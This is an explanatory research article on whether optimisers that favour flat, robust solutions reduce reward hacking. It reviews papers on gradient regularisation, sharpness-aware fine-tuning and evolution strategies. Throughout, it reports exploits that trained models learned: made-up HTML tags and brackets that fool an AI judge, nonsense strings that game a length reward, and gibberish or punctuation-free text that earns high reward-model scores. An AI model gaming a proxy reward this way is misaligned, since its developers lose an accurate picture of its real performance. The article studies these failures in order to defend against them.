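# Broad reward exploits: why length bias, sycophancy, confident tone and test special-casing survive optimisers that seek robust solutions

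## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and optimisers that prefer flat regions

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is the tendency of AI systems to score well on the measure their developers train them on without doing what the developers wanted. It affects game-playing programs, image generators and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. One proposed defence is to use a training method that prefers robust solutions, meaning solutions that still score well after small changes to the system. Such a method would tend to avoid tricks that work only under precise conditions, because small changes break them. But some of the most familiar tricks do not seem to need precise conditions, including longer answers, flattery, a confident tone and code that only satisfies the tests. Whether the defence works against these tricks depends on how the training works and what "robust"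 means in it.

### Proxy reward and true reward

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. That distribution depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which a large model has billions. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning that it defines a distribution over possible responses to every prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-reward responses more probable. In a common version, the model writes several responses to one prompt, a scoring system grades each, and the update makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

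What the developers want from all this is the true reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a function $R^*(s,a)$ that gives a number to every prompt $s$ and response $a$. Nobody has this function. Training uses a proxy reward $\tilde R(s,a)$ in its place, and the quantity that actually goes up during training is the policy's average proxy reward,

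$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\tilde R(s,a)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the proxy is a reward model, a second network that learns from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

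$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two summaries of the same article have rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so 73 annotators in a hundred should prefer the better summary. A gap of 3 would make it 95, and a gap of zero 50. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also predict 73, because the formula depends only on the gap. When a reward model is trained, only the annotators' choices are known, so training adjusts the network to make those choices probable. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(R(s,a_w) - R(s,a_l))$ over pairs of a winning response $a_w$ and a losing one $a_l$. With a gap of 1, the loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model ranks it as the annotator did and 1.31 if it has the order wrong.

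The comparisons come from responses that the initial policy wrote. Once training has changed the policy, it writes responses unlike any in that data, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result. A typical rule-based reward for a mathematics problem adds a term for a correct final answer to a term for putting that answer in the required format. Where many answers could be right, as with proofs, another language model can score the response, using a correct answer for reference if there is one. All of these rewards are proxies in the sense above. A rule checks only what somebody thought to write into it, even though it looks more trustworthy than a reward model.

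### Exploits and the KL penalty

A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close will see more closed calls. Some of the increase may come from solving problems faster, and some from hanging up on callers. Hanging up is an exploit, a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without a matching rise in the true reward.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with seven billion weights to give short answers, using a reward based only on length. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's response and the shortest correct answer. When the prompt asked for one primary colour, the reference answer was "Red", so any three-character response earned the maximum reward. Some training runs ended with the model producing short strings of nonsense symbols.

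The standard protection against this sort of thing is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\tilde R(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],$$

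where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The reasoning is that the proxy should be fairly accurate for responses like those of the initial policy, so the policy should stay near them. In the conciseness experiment the nonsense appeared in some runs with $\beta$ at 0 or 0.01, and larger values prevented it.

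A KL penalty discourages rare exploits much more than ones the reference model already produces often. Suppose the reference model would write a certain nonsense string once in a million tries, and the policy comes to write it half the time, with the probabilities of all other responses shrinking in proportion. The KL divergence is then about 6.2. If the exploit is instead a habit that the reference model already shows in a quarter of its responses, raising that share to half gives a divergence of only 0.14.

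The penalty also discourages improvement, since a policy has to change to get better. Ackermann and colleagues note that in practice it slows training and may not help performance. They add that recent recipes for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, though the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. Dropping it is riskier when the proxy is a reward model or a judge. This motivates interest in a method that steers the policy away from regions where the proxy is wrong without limiting how far the policy can move.

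### Sharp peaks and flat regions

The average proxy reward $J(\theta)$ can be pictured as a reward landscape, where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the average reward at that setting. Training starts somewhere on this landscape and climbs. The landscape could be drawn for a model with two weights, but with billions we have to rely on algebra, and intuitions from real hills sometimes fail.

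The preference for flat ground came from supervised learning, where a network fits labelled examples and the worry is how it will do on new ones. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked flat minima of the training error to good generalisation in 1997, and Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found across six network set-ups that training with large batches of data led to sharper minima and to worse accuracy on test data. (Error is something to minimise and reward something to maximise, so a minimum in that literature corresponds to a peak here.)

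Informally, a solution is flat if the height changes slowly over a relatively large neighbourhood, and sharp if it changes rapidly within a small one. Ackermann and colleagues give a version with numbers in it. A maximum $\theta^*$ of the reward is flat with radius $\mathcal{E}$ and tolerance $\hat L$ if

$$J(\theta^*) - J(\theta^* + \epsilon) \le \hat L \quad \text{for every shift } \epsilon \text{ of the weights with } \|\epsilon\| \le \mathcal{E}.$$

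A peak counts as flat if no shift of length up to $\mathcal{E}$, in any direction, lowers the proxy reward by more than $\hat L$. Flatness is therefore a matter of degree, and a peak can meet this condition at one radius but not at a larger one.

The phrase "in any direction" matters in that definition because a sharp minimum can be flat in most directions. Keskar and colleagues sampled points around their sharp minima and found that the error rose steeply along only around 5 per cent of the dimensions, while most other directions were fairly flat. Measured sharpness also depends on which directions are searched. For the large-batch solution of one image classifier, their sharpness score was about 925 when they searched the whole space for the worst nearby point and about 25 when they searched a random subspace of 100 dimensions.

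Sharpness also depends on how the weights encode a function, and many settings of the weights may produce the same behaviour. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) analyses a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the data perfectly, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. But adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the product from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second. The minimum near (1, 1) is therefore flat, while the one near the axis, at (10, 0.1), is sharp.

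### Three ways of seeking flat ground

A toy landscape with a single weight illustrates what the methods do. It has a narrow peak with height $10 - 50x^2$ and, some way off, a broad hill with height $8 - 0.5x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the top of each. An optimiser that maximises height alone, and can find both, ends up on the narrow peak.

**Sharpness-aware minimisation.** Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed judging a setting of the weights by the worst point near it. They wrote it for errors. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, carry it over to rewards for image generators, and in the notation used here the objective is

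$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} J(\theta + \epsilon).$$

The method looks for the weights with the highest worst-case reward inside a small ball of radius $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the worst-case reward is 5.5 for the narrow peak and 7.96 for the broad hill, so the hill scores higher. Finding the exact worst point is infeasible in billions of dimensions, so the method approximates it. It takes a step of length $\rho$ in the direction in which the reward falls fastest, computes the gradient (the direction and steepness of the climb) at that worse point, then goes back and applies this gradient to the original weights. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of the usual one. On a standard image-classification benchmark, Foret and colleagues used this method to reduce one network's test error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent. To make the comparison fair, they allowed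 the ordinary runs up to twice as many passes through the data.

**Gradient regularisation.** Here the optimiser pays a charge for standing on steep ground:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_\theta J$ is the gradient and $\gamma$ sets the size of the charge. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 100 on the narrow peak and 0.01 on the broad hill. At the top itself it is zero on both. This looks like a fatal flaw, and Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, are explicit that the penalty vanishes wherever the gradient does and does not help training escape a local optimum once it is in the basin. The penalty acts on the route. It makes steep approaches expensive, and in a network with many equally good solutions a different route can end at a different solution. Barrett and Dherin also showed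 that plain gradient descent already contains a weak form of this penalty, because it moves in finite steps, and that the effect grows with the step size.

Deliberately adding the penalty adds little to the training time of language models. Ackermann and colleagues estimate its gradient by moving the weights slightly along the reward gradient, recomputing the gradient and taking the difference. In their mathematics experiments, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

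**Evolution strategies.** The last method replaces the worst neighbour with the average one:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[J(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

Evolution strategies look for the weights with the best average reward when random Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ shifts every weight. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe this averaged objective as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original. The method makes several copies of the network, adds different noise to each, runs each copy on the task, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models gets its randomness from the choice of tokens and keeps the weights fixed while the model writes. Qiu and colleagues ran evolution strategies on models with billions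 of weights using only 30 noisy copies per step.

The noise scale $\sigma$ sets the amount of blurring, and with very small noise the method comes close to following the ordinary gradient. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows this effect on artificial landscapes with two weights. In one, the reward rises along a path that steadily narrows. Plain gradient following followed the path to its end, while evolution strategies with a large $\sigma$ stalled early because too many of the noisy copies would have fallen off the path further along. Another landscape was a hill with a hole of zero reward at its summit. With large noise, the search centred itself in the hole, because the copies around it scored well even though the centre scored nothing.

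On the toy landscape, noise of scale 0.3 gives the same values as the worst case, 5.5 and 7.96, only because the landscape has one dimension. With many weights, the steepest direction sets the worst case near a smooth peak, while the average depends on the curvature summed over all directions. Evolution strategies may therefore accept a narrow ridge that sharpness-aware minimisation rejects, if the remaining directions are flat enough. So "robust" means slightly different things even among methods that all perturb the weights.

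Ackermann's and Qiu's groups report less reward hacking with methods of this kind, as do Kim and Sim for image generators. However, $J$ in all three objectives is the average proxy reward, and the true reward $R^*$ appears in none of them. If the broad hill in the toy landscape had been the exploit and the narrow peak the honest solution, every number above would have been the same and the optimiser would have chosen the exploit. The defence therefore depends on whether exploits sit on the sharp peaks that these methods avoid, an empirical fact that we cannot derive from the mathematics of flatness.

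## The argument that exploits sit on narrow peaks

The case for using robust optimisation against reward hacking comes down to a short argument:

1. Exploits occupy sharp regions of the proxy reward.
2. Intended behaviour occupies flatter regions.
3. A robustness-seeking optimiser, such as any of the three methods above, avoids sharp regions.
4. So a robustness-seeking optimiser filters out exploits and keeps the intended behaviour.

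The claim about optimisers is the safest, because researchers designed these methods to favour broad peaks. The conclusion also requires that exploits sit on narrow peaks and intended behaviour on broad ones. If both sat on narrow peaks, the optimiser would steer away from both and learn little. If both peaks were equally broad, the optimiser would favour whichever behaviour earned more proxy reward.

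Three research groups argue that exploits sit on narrow peaks, each with a hedge. Ackermann and colleagues, who train language models, argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy. Kim and Sim, who train image generators, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for a person to notice flips a classifier's answer. An optimiser that follows the gradient of a reward model may find similar changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked setting of the weights usually has few good settings around it. The words "often" and "usually" matter because an optimiser that seeks robust solutions would filter out only the sharp exploits.

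### From flat weights to an accurate proxy

Ackermann and colleagues give the most mathematical version of the argument. They want training to favour policies for which the proxy is accurate, and they measure accuracy by the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses written by the current policy. Training cannot minimise that loss directly, because doing so would require new comparisons from annotators at every step. They propose penalising the size of the gradient instead, and two propositions connect flatness to the loss.

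Proposition 3.3 shows that if the reward is flat under small changes to the weights, it is also flat under small changes to the responses. It treats a response as a point in a continuous space, which the policy produces by adding Gaussian noise $Z$ of fixed spread to a mean response $\mu_\theta(s)$. A small shift $\epsilon$ of the weights moves the mean response by about $\mathcal{J}\epsilon$, where the matrix $\mathcal{J}$ describes how the mean depends on each weight. Shifting the weights therefore has the same effect on the average reward as moving every response by one small vector. If the reward is flat for weight shifts up to radius $\mathcal{E}$ with tolerance $\hat L$, it is also flat, with the same tolerance, for response shifts up to some distance $D$. The proof assumes that shifting the weights can move the response in every direction. The distance $D$ is at most about $\|\mathcal{J}\|\mathcal{E}$,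 and it is smaller if some directions need larger weight shifts than others.

The next assumption concerns the proxy. It has to be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most $\kappa$ for each unit of distance between responses. Suppose the reward, averaged over the noise, had slope $g$ at the mean response. A step of length $D$ straight downhill would then cost at least $gD - \kappa D^2/2$. Flatness means that no such step costs more than $\hat L$, so $g$ cannot exceed $\hat L/D + \kappa D/2$. Undoing the averaging adds one more term, and the slope of the proxy itself at the mean response is at most

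$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

A gentle slope makes sharp pairs unlikely, where a sharp pair is two responses at most $\delta$ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. When $K/\delta$ is larger than $G$, no sharp pair exists within $r = (K/\delta - G)/\kappa$ of the mean response. The policy can produce one only if the noise moves at least one of the two responses further than $r$ from the mean, which has probability at most $2P(\|Z\| > r)$.

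For example, suppose responses vary along one dimension with noise of standard deviation 1, and $\kappa = 0.5$, $D = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$ and $K = 3$. If a shift of length $D$ can lower the average reward by no more than 0.5, at most 0.6 per cent of pairs are sharp. If it can lower the average reward by as much as 0.9, the limit rises to 35 per cent.

Proposition 3.4 goes from sharp pairs to mistakes. It assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, which means that the true rewards of two responses never differ by more than a constant $\ell$ times the distance between them. Two responses at most $\delta$ apart then have true rewards within $\ell\delta$ of each other. If the proxy puts them more than $K$ apart, and $K$ is larger than $\ell\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about this pair. With $K = 3$ and $\ell\delta = 1$, the proxy predicts that at least 95 annotators in a hundred prefer one of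 the responses, while the correct figure is at most 73. Averaged over all pairs, the proxy's loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell\delta)\big)^2\; P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

In the example, the probability is multiplied by 0.098, so if one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least about 0.01.

Sharp pairs guarantee some error, but a proxy without them can still be inaccurate, because the inequality then gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any proxy. For example, a proxy could rank every pair the wrong way round, with a true gap of 0.5 in favour of one response and a proxy gap of 0.5 in favour of the other. This proxy has no sharp pairs at the threshold of 3, yet its excess loss is about 0.12, twelve times the minimum in the previous example. An optimiser could eliminate every sharp pair and leave this kind of error untouched.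 Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the error that comes from overly sharp maxima, and they do not show whether gradient regularisation keeps a policy out of regions where the proxy is flat and wrong.

Text also fits the assumptions badly. A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so the policy is not Gaussian, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using distance in meaning, perhaps computed from the language model's internal representations. By that measure, a wrong answer is close to the same wrong answer with odd brackets around it, and a judge that rewards the brackets creates a sharp pair. But "the answer is 41" may be just as close to "the answer is 42", and only one of them is right. The true reward then jumps between neighbours, which violates the Lipschitz assumption. Ackermann and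 colleagues concede that someone could raise this objection for reasoning tasks. At best, then, the propositions make it plausible that flatness and accuracy go together in language models, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Sharpness and proxy error during training

Measuring how wrong a proxy is requires a true reward, so Ackermann and colleagues built a Reddit summarisation task that has one. They used an existing reward model with eight billion weights, which they call the gold model, in place of the annotators. They trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices between pairs of summaries. They then scored the results with the gold model.

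They trained a policy with one billion weights on this proxy using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Every 200 steps, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, which reset the penalty to zero. After each of these reference resets, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) spiked. Once the reward levelled off, three quantities fell together: the gradient norm, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the gold model's choices, and the sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward over 32 random shifts of the weights.

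The theory predicts this link between sharpness and error, but the measurements are coarse. Random shifts can miss the few steep directions in a large network, as in the random-subspace search of Keskar and colleagues. A large gradient norm is also ambiguous, because it accompanied the fastest improvement in the summarisation runs but rose in another experiment, with an AI judge, as the policy began to fool the judge.

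A small gradient norm is also an unclear sign, because a policy that has fully adopted an exploit can produce one. If the policy uses the same trick in every response and gets the same score each time, no score differs from its group's average, and the GRPO gradient is zero.

Kim and Sim found a similar association in images. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward model called HPSv2. Throughout training, they measured sharpness as how far the reward fell when they changed each image slightly in the direction that lowered it most. They had no true reward to compare this with, so they used the scores of two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images from sharper parts of the HPSv2 landscape tended to score worse on the other two models. However, quantities measured along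 a training run tend to drift together whatever the cause, so these correlations cannot show that sharpness made the images worse. Testing that would require changing the sharpness and measuring the effect.

### What happens when training avoids sharp regions

Reference resets add no explicit gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the weak penalty already implicit in gradient descent, which has time to act if training continues after the reward has levelled off. On the summarisation task, resets raised the one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Two of the other three models improved by 8 and 16 points, and the third stayed at about 82 per cent.

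A simpler explanation would be that resets just weaken the KL penalty. The best policy under a penalty with price $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum picks up the same factor again, and after $k$ rounds the result is

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\big(k\tilde R/\beta\big),$$

which is also the optimum of a single round at the lower price $\beta/k$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried lower prices, and also a price that fell in steps to match the resets. The falling price helped, but neither alternative matched the resets. Around step 1,200, runs with and without resets had similar proxy rewards, while the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

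That counts against the simple explanation but does not establish that flatness is the cause. In their appendix, Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets over a falling KL coefficient to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. A moving reference would do that whether or not the landscape is flat. They also tried resets with direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and saw little change. They suggest that there are no sharp peaks to avoid without a reward model. This fits the flatness argument, but other differences between the methods could also explain the result.

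Explicit gradient regularisation is a more direct test, because its strength can be varied. On the summarisation task, stronger regularisation gave a lower Bradley–Terry loss for the proxy. With strong regularisation, the loss could fall below its value at the start of training, which Ackermann and colleagues did not see with resets or an ordinary KL penalty. This is the best evidence that gradient regularisation moves a policy towards responses on which the proxy is accurate.

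They then removed the KL penalty and used gradient regularisation alone on two more tasks. The first, AlpacaFarm, is a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose between pairs of responses, and a reward model was trained on its choices. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the trained policy's responses with reference responses to give a win rate. The second, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so it is scored by accuracy. The table gives Ackermann and colleagues' results in per cent for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights.

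| Training method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K with AI judge, 0.5B | GSM8K with AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

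On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation performed best at every model size, with the largest lead for the 3B model. For the 1.5B model, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, from the first fine-tuning to the reward model and the policy. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. In the run with the most accurate reward model, reference resets slightly beat gradient regularisation. This fits the theory, since a more accurate reward model has fewer mistakes to exploit.

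In the GSM8K runs shown in the table, the proxy for correctness was a judge with 1.5 billion weights, which was given the problem and the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply, while the smaller policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy had learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. The larger policy started at 37.5 per cent accuracy and finished at 1.9 per cent. A KL penalty and gradient regularisation each prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation reached higher accuracy.

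This is the argument's clearest success. The answer key measured the outcome, and fooling the judge cannot change the key. The exploit also seems likely to sit on a narrow peak, because it consists of strings that nobody would normally write and that happened to work on one small judge.

Other gains are harder to explain by sharp exploits. When a rule replaced the judge on GSM8K, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness, which a wrong answer could not get, and up to 3 for formatting. Gradient regularisation still raised the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 56.2 per cent, with a small loss of formatting reward. On MATH, which is harder, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 per cent. After the first 250 steps, the unregularised model got worse on the harder questions, while the regularised one kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues regard too much attention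 to formatting or to easy questions as a kind of reward hacking, but there is no obvious reason why correct formatting should be a sharp behaviour. They also report that training was more stable with regularisation, which might be enough to explain these gains.

The link to the theory is also weaker because the penalty that worked best only approximates the theoretical one. In the exact version, the model with shifted weights would write new responses for the second gradient that the penalty requires. The published version reuses the old responses, which takes less compute. In a comparison on the summarisation task with one run per setting, the best win rate was 58.4 per cent with reused responses and 53.0 per cent with new ones. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier gradients when the responses are new.

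For image generators, Kim and Sim's reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning perturbs both the image and the weights. It generates an image and shifts the pixels a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It also shifts the generator's weights in their own worst direction. Training then follows the gradient of the reward at the shifted image. A detail that scores well only at exact pixel values gets little reward after such a shift. The method needs no change to the reward model.

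AlignProp is an existing method for training image generators on a reward model. On HPSv2's test prompts, it raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, which suggests mild reward hacking. With the flattened reward, HPSv2 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The effects were small for the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Its PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.33 after training with a method called DRTune, and 22.41 after DRTune with the flattened reward.

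The large rise in the HPSv2 score is odd, because HPSv2 was the proxy, and a filter that only blocked exploits should lower the proxy reward or leave it unchanged. Flattening seems to have also made the reward easier to optimise, which may account for some of the improvement on the other scores.

### Evolution strategies and the conciseness reward

In Qiu and colleagues' conciseness experiment, all the runs that ended in nonsense symbols used GRPO. Evolution strategies produced no nonsense on the same reward, even though they had no KL penalty.

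Even without the runs that hacked the reward, GRPO did worse than evolution strategies. Its best setting reached a mean reward of 0.911 with a KL divergence of 1.59 from the original model, while the best setting for evolution strategies reached 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81. Results from evolution strategies also varied less between the four runs at each setting. The experiment was small, however. An early version of the paper lists two training questions, a sum and a riddle about penguins, and eight evaluation questions.

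Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. Their explanation applies the narrow-peak argument directly to weights. Evolution strategies optimise the average score across nearby weight settings, so a setting that hacks the reward gains little if its neighbours score badly.

They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on narrow peaks, which is that evolution strategies avoided the exploit because their runs never produced it. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol that scores well and then reinforce it. In the runs with evolution strategies, each noisy copy of the model wrote its most probable token at every step, which made a stray symbol much less likely to appear.

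If nonsense sits on a narrow peak, evolution strategies should move away from it even when they start there, whereas they might stay if they had merely failed to find it. One could test for a narrow peak by adding noise to the weights of a model that already writes nonsense and measuring how much reward it loses. Qiu and colleagues propose more generally that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward landscape, but they write that direct evidence for this is still missing. They still claim "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" in their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

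### Exploits that the training signal and the final score share

An experiment can reveal an exploit only if it includes a measure that scores the exploit differently than the proxy does. GSM8K's answer key does this well. The easiest way to get wrong answers past the judge turned out to be brackets and tags, but the answer key would also have exposed a broad exploit, such as a confident tone or extra length, if that had been easier.

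AlpacaFarm had no such independent check. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences that trained the reward model and judged the final comparison. If it favoured a feature that users do not care about, the reward model would learn to favour that feature and the policy would learn to produce it. The final judge would share the reward model's error and count the feature as an improvement.

The bias need not be large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 52.8 per cent corresponds to an average lead of 0.11 over the reference responses, and 59.2 per cent to a lead of 0.37. If GPT-4.1 Nano gave a bonus of 0.26 to a useless feature, and the policy trained with gradient regularisation adopted that feature while the one trained with the KL penalty did not, the bonus could account for the whole difference between them. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the win rates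 would be the same if it had.

Ackermann and colleagues do not report response lengths, which would help to check for length bias, the most familiar bias of this kind. Their training settings list an output length of 106 tokens for these experiments, which appears to be an upper limit. If so, the policy had little room to gain by writing more, and the experiment provides little evidence for or against length bias.

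The summarisation task has a milder form of the same problem. Errors that only the small reward model makes can be detected, because the gold model scores them differently. But the gold model defines the true reward, including any biases it has, so a policy that caters to those biases counts as succeeding.

Kim and Sim scored their images with reward models other than the one they trained on. This is a better check as long as those models have different weaknesses, a condition Kim and Sim state themselves. If all three reward models overrated strong contrast, for example, a generator that overused contrast would score higher on all three. They also asked 17 people to compare images, but they describe this study as supporting evidence and say it is too small for definite conclusions.

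In the conciseness experiment, the main comparison reported the length-based reward and the KL divergence but not correctness. A short wrong answer is harder to spot than nonsense symbols, and because the reward depends on length, "Milan" gets the same reward as "Paris" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" However, the low KL divergence makes it likely that the models trained with evolution strategies still answered sensibly.

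None of this shows how the method behaves when an exploit is flat. In their discussion of limitations, Ackermann and colleagues write that if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, gradient regularisation may favour them and could even cause reward hacking, and that a low gradient norm would then be misleading. They advise users to monitor separately for kinds of reward hacking that their theory does not cover. They did not see the problem in their own experiments and know of no proxy with such maxima, although reward models' tendency to score longer answers higher is an obvious candidate.

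## Four senses in which an exploit can be broad

Calling the preference for long answers a flat maximum mixes a claim about behaviour with a claim about weights. Padding may earn reward across many questions, wordings and judges, but a model that pads its answers might still stop doing so, or lose its reward, when its weights change slightly. Robustness-seeking optimisers mostly work by changing weights, while most of what researchers know about familiar exploits concerns behaviour.

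### Weights, responses, prompts and evaluators

An exploit's advantage is the extra proxy reward it earns over an honest response to the same prompt. Its width is how large a change it tolerates before most of that advantage is gone. There are four things one could change:

- the weights, by adding random noise to the model and checking whether it still behaves the same way and earns the same reward;
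- the response, by rewording, shortening or reformatting it and scoring it again;
- the prompt, by trying other prompts and counting on how many of them the exploit pays;
- the evaluator, by showing the same response to other reward models, AI judges or people and counting how many also overrate it.

The four senses affect training differently. Training raises $J(\theta)$, which is an average over prompts, so an exploit that works on more prompts has a higher peak, though not necessarily a wider one. A trick that gains 5 points on 2 per cent of prompts adds 0.1 to the average, while one that gains half a point on 80 per cent adds 0.4. Breadth across responses matters because the policy samples its words, so an exploit that needs one exact wording earns the reward only when the policy produces that wording. When a single reward model or judge does the scoring, whether the exploit also works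 on other evaluators has no effect on $J$.

Of the robustness-seeking methods described so far, only Kim and Sim's perturbs the response as well as the weights.

### Exploits that are broad in one sense and narrow in another

Some gibberish earns a high reward on almost every prompt. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) took the numbers that one language model output to represent tokens and decoded them with another model's vocabulary, which turned sensible text into gibberish. They scored the gibberish with a reward model that ranked first on a standard test, then trained the first model on those scores, using GRPO without a KL penalty. On 100 test prompts, 97.6 per cent of its responses outscored the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same prompt. The gibberish had a mean reward of 33.6, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

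This exploit is broad over prompts but fragile under some changes to the response. When Zhang and colleagues cut the last 256 of 2,048 tokens, the mean reward fell from above 30 to about 7. Random tokens had a mean reward of −3.4, so the reward model does not give high scores to all nonsense. The eight responses that the trained model sampled for each prompt all scored about the same, from 32.2 to 35.0 on average. The exploit therefore survives the variation in the model's own writing, but not the loss of the last eighth of the text. It is also narrow over evaluators if they include people, because anyone can see that the text is gibberish.

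Some exploits work on only one reward model even though they need no special string. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Gemma 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. People who compared these responses with ordinary ones agreed that the attack had worked in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases, respectively. The punctuation exploit doesn't depend on the exact words, so it would probably survive most rewordings.

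The attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is partly a result of the training, which was designed to find responses on which two reward models disagree. For the attack on Nemotron 340B, the second model was Llama-Nemotron 70B, so the attack was almost guaranteed not to transfer to it. The attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B used a different second model and still did not transfer to Nemotron 340B. That is better evidence that exploits can be specific to one reward model, but we can infer little from it about how common such exploits are.

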